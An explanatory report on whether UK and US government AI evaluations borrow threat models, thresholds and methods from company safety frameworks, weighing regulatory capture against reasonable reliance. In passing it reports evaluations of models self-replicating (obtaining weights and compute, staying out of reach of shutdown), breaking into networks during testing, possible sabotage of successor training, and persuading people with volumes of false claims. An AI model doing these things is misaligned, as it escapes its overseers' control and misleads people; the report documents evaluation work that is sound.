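# Do government AI tests borrow their risk thresholds and methods from AI companies?

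## What a government AI test consists of and which parts can be borrowed

The UK and US governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, often before the models are released to the public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the UK's tests, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) runs the US tests. The companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test for many of the same abilities. Each follows a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

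Government and company AI tests overlap a good deal, partly because the companies and evaluators close to them were the first to write down many of the ideas. The overlap could be regulatory capture or reasonable reliance on the people who know most, depending on which parts of a test a government borrows, so it helps to look at the parts separately.

### The four parts

A government AI test has a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation method and a consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all four, and its clearest example is biology.

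The threat model describes who could cause what harm with an AI system, and by what steps. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI worries about "terror events by non-state actors using known reference-class threats". This means terrorists could make an existing kind of weapon, with an AI model supplying the expert knowledge and laboratory help they lack.

The threshold is the level of ability at which the company starts to treat a model as more dangerous. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model, using the tools available in 2021. Evaluators call this difference uplift. High is a capability threshold, whereas a risk threshold would state how much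 expected or possible harm is unacceptable. OpenAI comes close to a risk threshold by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it gives no probability for those figures.

The evaluation method covers the tasks, tools, scoring and procedure used to determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Companies borrow methods too. OpenAI, for example, says its team "develops or adopts evaluations designed to track progress on each of these capabilities".

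Another part of a test is what happens when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI says it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A company can change one part and leave the others alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a change in the consequences when Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. Some steps that Anthropic had promised to take regardless of what its rivals did became recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will "strive to advance". Anthropic kept an unconditional promise to apply stronger protections to models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

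Companies also revise their thresholds, so a government that copies one has to decide whether to copy later changes too. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Google DeepMind (2025), in an update dated April 2026, added a new tier of "tracked capability levels". In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework after its model Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyberattack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

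Borrowing a method also differs from borrowing a threshold. It matters little who wrote a set of hacking puzzles if they measure hacking ability well and the company has not trained its model on the answers. A threshold, however, includes a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and the company selling the model has an interest in where it is set.

### Where the company thresholds came from

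The idea of a safety framework came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In 2023 METR proposed that developers adopt what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its own framework on 18 December. OpenAI still credits METR's proposal in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

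METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that these companies have given it access to their models. It also partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A government that uses METR's work is borrowing from an organization that sells no models but depends on model companies for much of what it studies.

Governments helped the frameworks spread. The UK government asked companies to publish their AI safety policies, a request it discussed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. A larger step came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it could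 reduce them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so long as someone could assess whether the model had breached it.

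So two governments asked the companies to set the thresholds and gave governments an advisory role, which complicates any claim that industry brought its own standards into public policy unnoticed. But at the close of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. IBM, which signed at Seoul, had only summarised its existing governance practices, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, all but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight companies set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. The most common threat models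 are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere focuses more on malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination than on catastrophe.

Companies that share a threat model still word the threshold differently. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic describes the inexperienced person a model might help as having something like an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI specifies a "basic relevant technical background," and the Emirati company G42 specifies "only introductory biology experience." A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds but not another. Because there is no single industry threshold to borrow, a government would have to pick one or write its own.

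### The government testers and their access

AISI began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests AI systems but does not regulate them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it should stay that way because regulatory powers would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

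The AI Security Institute described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, about a year after it started. It chooses what to test for by looking for the greatest potential harm, and favours areas where a government has expertise, such as national security. It had begun to map pathways to harm, which often requires sensitive information about threat actors, and to derive capability thresholds from those pathways. Its longer-term ambition was to state in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold, so in its first year it was testing without a finished set of thresholds.

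The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other parts of the government take part.

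The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that in May 2026 no statute required these tests, a company could withdraw from its agreement at any time, and the centre could neither delay nor block a release. Under these terms, a government tester can write its own threat model, threshold and method, but cannot attach a legal consequence to the result. The company decides what to do after an alarming score, under a framework that it wrote and can rewrite.

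### How a test runs: OpenAI's o1 in December 2024

The joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1 is still a good example because the testers published where their tasks came from, though later models have far surpassed o1's scores. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies were then called, had access to the model for a limited period before its public release. Each ran its own tests, and they gave OpenAI their first findings before the release. The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. The testers compared o1 with four models already on the market: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

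| Domain | Tester | Source of the tasks | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US | Cybench, 40 public challenges compiled by Stanford researchers | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber | UK | 15 public competition challenges and 32 private ones | 36% at "apprentice" level | 46% |
| Biology | US | LAB-Bench, public multiple-choice questions on laboratory research | Broadly level with the best reference models | |
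| Software and AI development | US | MLAgentBench, nine public machine-learning tasks | 48% | 49% |
| Software and AI development | UK | 14 families of tasks, just over half adapted from METR | 50% on software engineering | 67% |

(The technical report also gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in one place. Its detailed results and the summary in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both have 36%.)

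The cyber tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The model worked as an agent, using software tools over multiple steps, and had ten attempts at each challenge. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

Most of the borrowed material came from universities and METR. The UK institute took many of its software and reasoning tasks from METR, along with most of its estimates of how long a human expert would need for them. OpenAI contributed little. One family of tasks, in which the model has to cope with faulty tools, came from OpenAI's public collection. An OpenAI evaluation also inspired the US institute's scoring of the machine-learning tasks, though the institute built the procedure independently. OpenAI's models had no visible advantage on the faulty-tools task, where o1 succeeded in 24%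 of its attempts, o1-preview in 73% and the newer Claude in 72%.

Governments supplied some things that no company framework contained. Internal and external specialists wrote the UK's 32 private challenges to capture particular kinds of misuse, and because the tasks are private, they are less likely to have leaked into a model's training data. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed records of the US cyber runs. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

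Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They tried these changes on a development set of tasks before the full run. The AI Security Institute also lists other elicitation methods, including changing a model's settings, training it further on the kind of task being tested, and building software around it. Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. When the US institute gave o1 a programming environment with biology packages, the model's score on questions about DNA and protein sequences rose significantly.

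A score therefore depends on how hard the tester tried, and too little effort makes a model look safer than it is. Companies sometimes make too little effort. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. A government that adopts a company's threshold still has reason to do its own elicitation.

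Safeguards also hide a model's abilities. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters, so a test of the finished product partly measures its refusals. In safeguards-off testing, evaluators use a version with few or none of these protections to see what someone could do after getting round them. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked the full set planned for release. AISI separately tests how hard the safeguards are to get round. A government tester can try to break the safeguards itself, but it depends on the company for a version built without them.

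US AISI and UK AISI warned against reading their results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". The findings were preliminary and applied to one early version. The UK institute could not estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities because only two of its tasks were at expert level and none matched the skills of a nation state. In biology, the US institute remained uncertain what the scores meant for real-world risk because it had no uplift studies, in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without an AI's help. Such studies are slow, and AISI reserves them for its most intensive tier of testing, which can take several weeks. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns uplift to novices, and a multiple-choice test that the model takes alone cannot show whether a novice would succeed with its help.

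The published report also contains no threshold, meaning a score at which the testers would have raised an alarm. They compared o1 with other models and with human experts. In this early case, the two governments borrowed methods, chiefly from academics and METR, but did not publicly adopt any company's risk threshold. Which of the four parts have government testers borrowed since then, and does the borrowing change what they find or what anyone does about it?

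## Two readings of a borrowed test: capture or reasonable reliance

A government tester might adopt a company's definition of a dangerous model word for word. Whether that is regulatory capture depends on the definition of capture, and scholars use more than one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, require both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that led to it. By that standard, adopting a good definition is not capture, however hard the company lobbied. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, also cite a looser definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour.

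The stricter definition of capture suits AI tests better. The companies build the models and began studying their dangers early, so a government that often agrees with them may do so because they are often right. A critic therefore has to show both that the company influenced the test and that a different test would have made the public safer.

The legal scholar Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, distinguishes strong capture, where regulation harms the public, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it could. The worry about AI tests is mostly weak capture, because a government test built on a company's ideas would probably catch some dangers but might miss those the company had little desire to look for.

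### How borrowing could amount to capture

The argument for capture begins with the choice of harms, because whoever lists the dangers to test for also decides which ones to leave out. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, gives an example from medicine. In 1937 the control lab of the American drug company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and passed it. Nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had begun to die, and it killed more than 100 people.

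What AI companies choose to test for influences which risks get attention. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's first safety framework in effect set the agenda for regulation. An AI ethics researcher complained that the focus on generating text and images let police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed.

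The next part of the case concerns the level of the risk threshold, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue it most fully in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. He considered it autocratic for experts to do both. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

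People can argue about a number like that, and a legislature can change it. When Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, no legislature or international body had agreed on one for AI, and they argue that the companies filled the gap. Company frameworks use the phrase "large-scale catastrophe" for what they aim to avoid, without defining how large or how likely. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment work to much more precise limits. Under the strictest of the four levels that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times someone needs it.

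A company also has a commercial reason to want its own standards written into public policy. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want regulation to codify what they already do, which would spare them new compliance costs and force their competitors to catch up. This may be the most plausible route to weak capture in AI testing, since it requires no bad faith from anyone in government. An official looking for best practice can find it at the leading company and turn it into a standard that the company already meets.

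Capture can also shape the concepts officials think with. Kwak studied American bank regulators in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when they loosened many rules and even let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models. He doubted that money or bad arguments could fully explain this. He proposed "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook through social influence. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. Kwak tells of a bank executive who met a visiting team from the new consumer protection agency in 2010. The executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team but who worked for the bank's regulator. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

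The economist Willem Buiter, whom Kwak quotes, called a similar process "cognitive regulatory capture", in which officials absorb the industry's interests and its perception of reality "as if by osmosis". In AI, the worry would be that government testers who learn the subject from company documents and former company staff find it hard to describe a danger in terms other than the companies' own.

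Khlaaf and Myers West think this has already happened to the word "safety". In engineering, a safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They accuse Google DeepMind of using safety cases to set targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets a target derived from a risk threshold society has accepted. They also object to testing a model's general capabilities, because a score on a set of puzzles cannot show that the model is fit for a particular job. They write that the UK institute took a similar approach.

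### How far the evidence for capture goes

Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, because regulators can always give another plausible reason for what they did. Bad results don't settle the matter either, since a sensible policy can turn out badly. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he repeats the concession and adds that it is hard to find data on such things as whose children go to school together. The same difficulty arises with AI tests. An official might adopt OpenAI's threshold about novices and biological weapons out of admiration for OpenAI or because novices with biological weapons are a real danger, and the published test would look the same either way.

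The surveys of influence also do not show that capture has occurred. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Influence over public discourse and knowledge was among the most common categories. But they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and a count based on news stories depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

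Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes in banking, which counts against the cultural version of the argument. But the interviews took place before the US centre signed its first testing agreements, so the experts were not judging the tests.

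A different objection to Khlaaf and Myers West is that they write mainly about military systems, where the issue is whether a model is dependable enough to help choose targets or run a command post. The UK institute mostly asks whether someone could use a model to do harm. A general capability test is a poor way to judge dependability in military use but a fairly good way to judge the risk of misuse, since a criminal with a capable model is not limited to the uses its developer intended.

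They also treated much of the talk about dangerous capabilities as speculative, a view that has not held up well. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Khlaaf herself points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. She still calls it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. Her point about who sets the threshold never depended on the models being weak, and if anything it matters more now that they are strong, because a misplaced threshold would do more damage.

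### How borrowing could be reasonable

The argument for reliance starts with who knows what. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "information deficit" between government and industry. Developers know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and which safeguards failed. Governments often do not, and it shows. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models at all, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were based there. A believer in cultural capture would want to know that.)

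The company's advantage is probably greatest in elicitation. Its engineers have spent months learning which prompts, tools and settings produce a model's best performance. An outside tester may have a few weeks, and may lose some of that time getting the model to work properly, as happened with o1.

If a government wrote its own detailed rules, they would also soon be out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulating by principles with regulating by rules. A principle might read "AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The rule is easier to enforce, and developers know exactly what it requires. But it also ties them to one technique in a field where new ones keep appearing,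 and it can encourage them to comply with the rule and stop thinking about safety.

Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that governments start mostly with principles, let companies work out how to meet them, and have regulators and third parties watch closely. Governments should urgently build their own expertise in the meantime, and the approach should probably shift towards rules over time. They defend reliance as a temporary stage, so a government that was still borrowing from companies years later, without having built anything of its own, would not be following their advice.

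The paper is unusually explicit about the assumptions behind its recommendation, and lists seven. One is that developers are best placed to innovate on safety, and another is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A third is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is also where the argument for capture starts. According to the paper, heavier use of rules might be better if these assumptions turn out to be wrong.

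An older theory explains when it makes sense to leave the details to firms. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of regulation by what the government requires. It can tell firms which technology to use, which works well if the firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can require a result, such as a limit on emissions, if it can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Or it can require each firm to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer call this third kind management-based regulation, and they think it is most justified where firms vary or change quickly and results are hard to measure.

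Advanced AI seems to fit that description. The technology changes within months, and the most important outcome is a rare disaster, which nobody can measure by waiting for it to happen.

Food safety regulation is an example of this arrangement. American meat inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff", which is a poor way to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry plant to write a plan identifying the points in its process where it could control contamination. The plant sets its own limit at each point, decides how often to check it, and keeps records. It does not need advance approval for the plan, but government inspectors can read the plan and the records, collect samples and take their own measurements. The plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated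 food.

A company's safety framework looks a lot like a plant's plan, with capability thresholds in place of the plant's limits. On this theory, a company-written limit is acceptable as long as an outsider can check it and act on what they find.

Shared terms are useful in their own right because AI tests can easily be run in ways that make their results impossible to compare. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, report that small changes in question wording or test structure can produce substantially different results. They want tests that other people can repeat and run on their own systems. If every government invented its own tasks and its own meaning of "novice", the US government would find it hard to check a worrying score from a British test.

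### Where reliance runs into trouble

A company can know more about its model than anyone else and still test it badly. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content. The test did not account for people cheaply removing the model's safeguards with a little more training, so it did not measure the actual danger. Anthropic also admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

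Coglianese and Lazer expected this kind of trouble. They assume that firms know more than the government about how to prevent harm, but add that firms have little motive to spend money on the public's behalf or to reveal what they know. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based methods can have positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" for society to base environmental protection mainly on these methods.

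It also matters a lot whether a company has to carry out its plan and whether the public can read it. Massachusetts requires factories that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not make them carry out the plans, and the public cannot read them. A safety framework with no law behind it is closer to these plans than to the meat plant's, although AI companies do publish their frameworks.

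Governments can get the benefit of shared terms without borrowing from companies, which weakens that argument for borrowing. They can agree on terms with one another or adopt those of an independent body. Paskov and colleagues point to METR's standard format for tasks and to Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, as early common tools, and neither came from a company that sells models. They also propose an independent body for the EU, a taskforce of researchers who would maintain and regularly update the standards, since a rigid standard can do harm in such a fast-moving field.

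Other proposals would keep the companies' expertise but take away their choice of standard. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme based on the certification of new aircraft, in which the regulator lists the requirements a model must meet before release. The company designs an experiment for each requirement and runs it after training, and the results must pass a compliance check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would give outsiders more of the work. They want independent auditors to choose the metrics and criteria, "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches".

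A government tester can also build up a collection of private tests, as the UK institute had begun to do with its unpublished hacking challenges. This is a strong argument against the claim that governments have to rely on company methods, at least in fields where the state has its own experts.

A private collection of hard tasks helps less with thresholds, because it can show that a model has become more capable without showing how capable is too capable. The main unsolved problems listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. A regulator that started from scratch would soon be asking the companies for help.

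Still, the theory of reliance justifies only some borrowing. Coglianese and Lazer take the goal of a regulation as given and ask only how best to reach it. Meat plants set their own limits, but the law already barred them from selling contaminated meat. This is close to Starr's division of labour, in which experts measure and society decides. The theory gives a government good reason to borrow tasks, elicitation techniques and even a company's account of how an attack would unfold, but not to let the company decide how many deaths would be too many or how likely they would have to be. Someone with public authority has to make that decision, for instance by adopting a common threshold based on expected harm.

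### Where an idea began and who controls it now

Critics of borrowed tests often don't distinguish the claim that an idea began in a company from the claim that the company controls it now, though either can be true without the other.

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, but each company now controls its own. The reverse happened on a small scale in the o1 test, where OpenAI had written the faulty-tools tasks but the UK institute decided how to use them and published o1's poor scores.

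A test's origin is therefore poor evidence of capture on its own. Control is better evidence but harder to establish, because a company can control parts of the testing process without having written any of the test. Brundage and colleagues note that when outside assessors use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. They place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where assessors rely more heavily on information from the company. Even a government that wrote every task and threshold itself could still need the company to provide the right version of the model in time.

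How a government borrows also affects who controls the test. If it copies a company's threshold into its own document, the wording stays the same until the government changes it. But a government that promises to test against the company's current framework lets the company change the test by editing its own policy, and companies do revise their thresholds.

A company that wrote a threshold can keep some influence over it even after the state takes control. Kwak worries that officials who are free to change a threshold may never think to do so if they learned the subject from the company that wrote it. And if a government turns a leading company's current practice into a public standard, it controls a standard that the company already meets.

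### Five questions to ask of each case

Neither side of this debate offers a checklist for telling capture from reasonable reliance. The five questions below are this report's own and are meant only for comparing the cases.

1. Who wrote each part? The threat model, threshold, method and consequence may have different authors, so the question needs four answers. A borrowed threshold needs more justification than a borrowed hacking puzzle.

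2. Who can change it? A government that revises a borrowed threshold on its own evidence has made it its own. If the government's version changes whenever the company's does, the company is still in charge. If nobody has revised it in years, Schuett and colleagues' worry about stale rules applies, whoever wrote it.

3. Could the test return a verdict the firm dislikes? The o1 test had no published failing mark, so the model could not fail. Where there is a mark, it matters whether existing models already pass comfortably. A test that no product has ever failed may be evidence of safe products or of a low bar, and it takes some knowledge of the products to tell which.

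4. Was an alternative available? Relying on a company is easier to defend if the government had no experts of its own and no university or independent evaluator had a better test. The answer can change quickly. Borrowing that was sensible in 2023, when the UK institute was a few weeks old, may be harder to excuse in 2026. Officials may also have overlooked an alternative that existed, and their own account of the decision is unlikely to mention it.

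5. What follows if state and firm disagree? A food inspector can find a meat plant in violation of the law, a power that the US centre lacked over AI companies in May 2026. Disagreements are also the most useful evidence on the other four questions. When the government and the company reach the same verdict, an outsider can rarely tell whether one followed the other or both were right.

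## Three risks the UK went on testing after companies dropped or downgraded them

The UK's AISI went on testing for three dangers after companies dropped or downgraded them in their safety frameworks. Anthropic downgraded self-replication in October 2024, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped cyberattacks in February 2026. If AISI only copied company frameworks, it would have stopped testing for each danger once the company stopped treating it as a reason to act.

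This is good evidence against simple copying, but it's weaker than it looks, because other companies kept some version of each risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion, and OpenAI kept self-replication on a lower-tier list of abilities that it studies but doesn't tie to safeguards. A tester that copied every risk mentioned by any company would have behaved in much the same way.

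The AI Security Institute (AISI) may also have started from the same ideas as the companies. In its first year it listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the manipulation of people's beliefs, and systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight. OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 similarly listed cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. But AISI also said it favoured areas where it would not duplicate others' work. By that rule, it has more reason to test a risk when companies lose interest in it.

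### Self-replication

An AI model self-replicates if it makes new copies of itself without anyone explicitly telling it to. The worry is that a model spread across the internet would be very hard to shut down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats self-replication as one of the abilities a model would need before people could lose control of it. AISI calls such a loss of control uncertain but says many experts take it seriously.

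ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, brought this idea into model testing. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals connected early versions of the model to a simple program that let them take actions on a computer. It then investigated whether the model could start with a little money and a cloud computing account, earn more money, and set up copies of itself. The model was not effective at this.

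Anthropic's first framework, published that September, turned the idea into a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model that reached it would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hoped governments would borrow from them, treating the companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation if the political will was there. He was less worried about companies later revising what they had promised, and has been frustrated to see people treat the original policy as a "sacred cow".

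In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a checkpoint. It explained in a changelog, reprinted in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it had picked the original threshold in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, its next tier of protections against misuse and theft of the model.

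The new checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that reached it would prompt further testing, and Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by then. A post about the change, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complained that self-replication now appeared only in parentheses. The old policy had covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, but the new one covered only security against thieves.

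By version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had dropped the checkpoint too. Its main concern about uncontrolled models was now what they might do inside the company. The new policy has a category for sabotage. For example, a model that staff rely on heavily might manipulate how the company trains its successors.

Anthropic's reason for the downgrade seems fair but incomplete. A company that admits it chose a threshold as a stopgap should probably change it once it knows more. But Anthropic said only that the levels it had first considered were too low, and it never set a higher level of self-replication at which stronger safeguards would apply.

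AISI published RepliBench, its self-replication benchmark, in April 2025, about six months after Anthropic's change removed the best-known company threshold for self-replication. AISI may have begun the work before the change, but it chose to finish and publish the benchmark afterward, so habit alone is a poor explanation for its continued testing.

AISI has since tracked models on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. Those 11 cover obtaining the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. In one task the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

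The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on those 11 evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five strongest models did best at the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and stay there.

AISI cautioned that these scores come from simplified tasks, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. At the time, AISI thought models were unlikely to manage this. The scores predate the models that took over whole simulated networks in 2026, so current models would probably score higher.

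None of this contradicts Anthropic's judgement about how much protection a given level of ability calls for, because AISI measured how well models can carry out the steps. AISI could accept that judgement entirely and still want to know how fast the ability was growing. In terms of the four parts of a test, AISI used a threat model that originated outside the companies, wrote its own tasks for it, and set no threshold.

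### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. It said it would instead handle the risk through limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic had never included persuasion. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its framework, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be risky but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

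AISI set out to understand AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Five of the eight researchers work at AISI. Based on the dates of the follow-up survey, the conversations probably began in late 2025, well after OpenAI had dropped the category.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, either a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. In the main experiment, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a topic unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

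| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies to argue about, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before, but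 their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

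The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers went back to participants in the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

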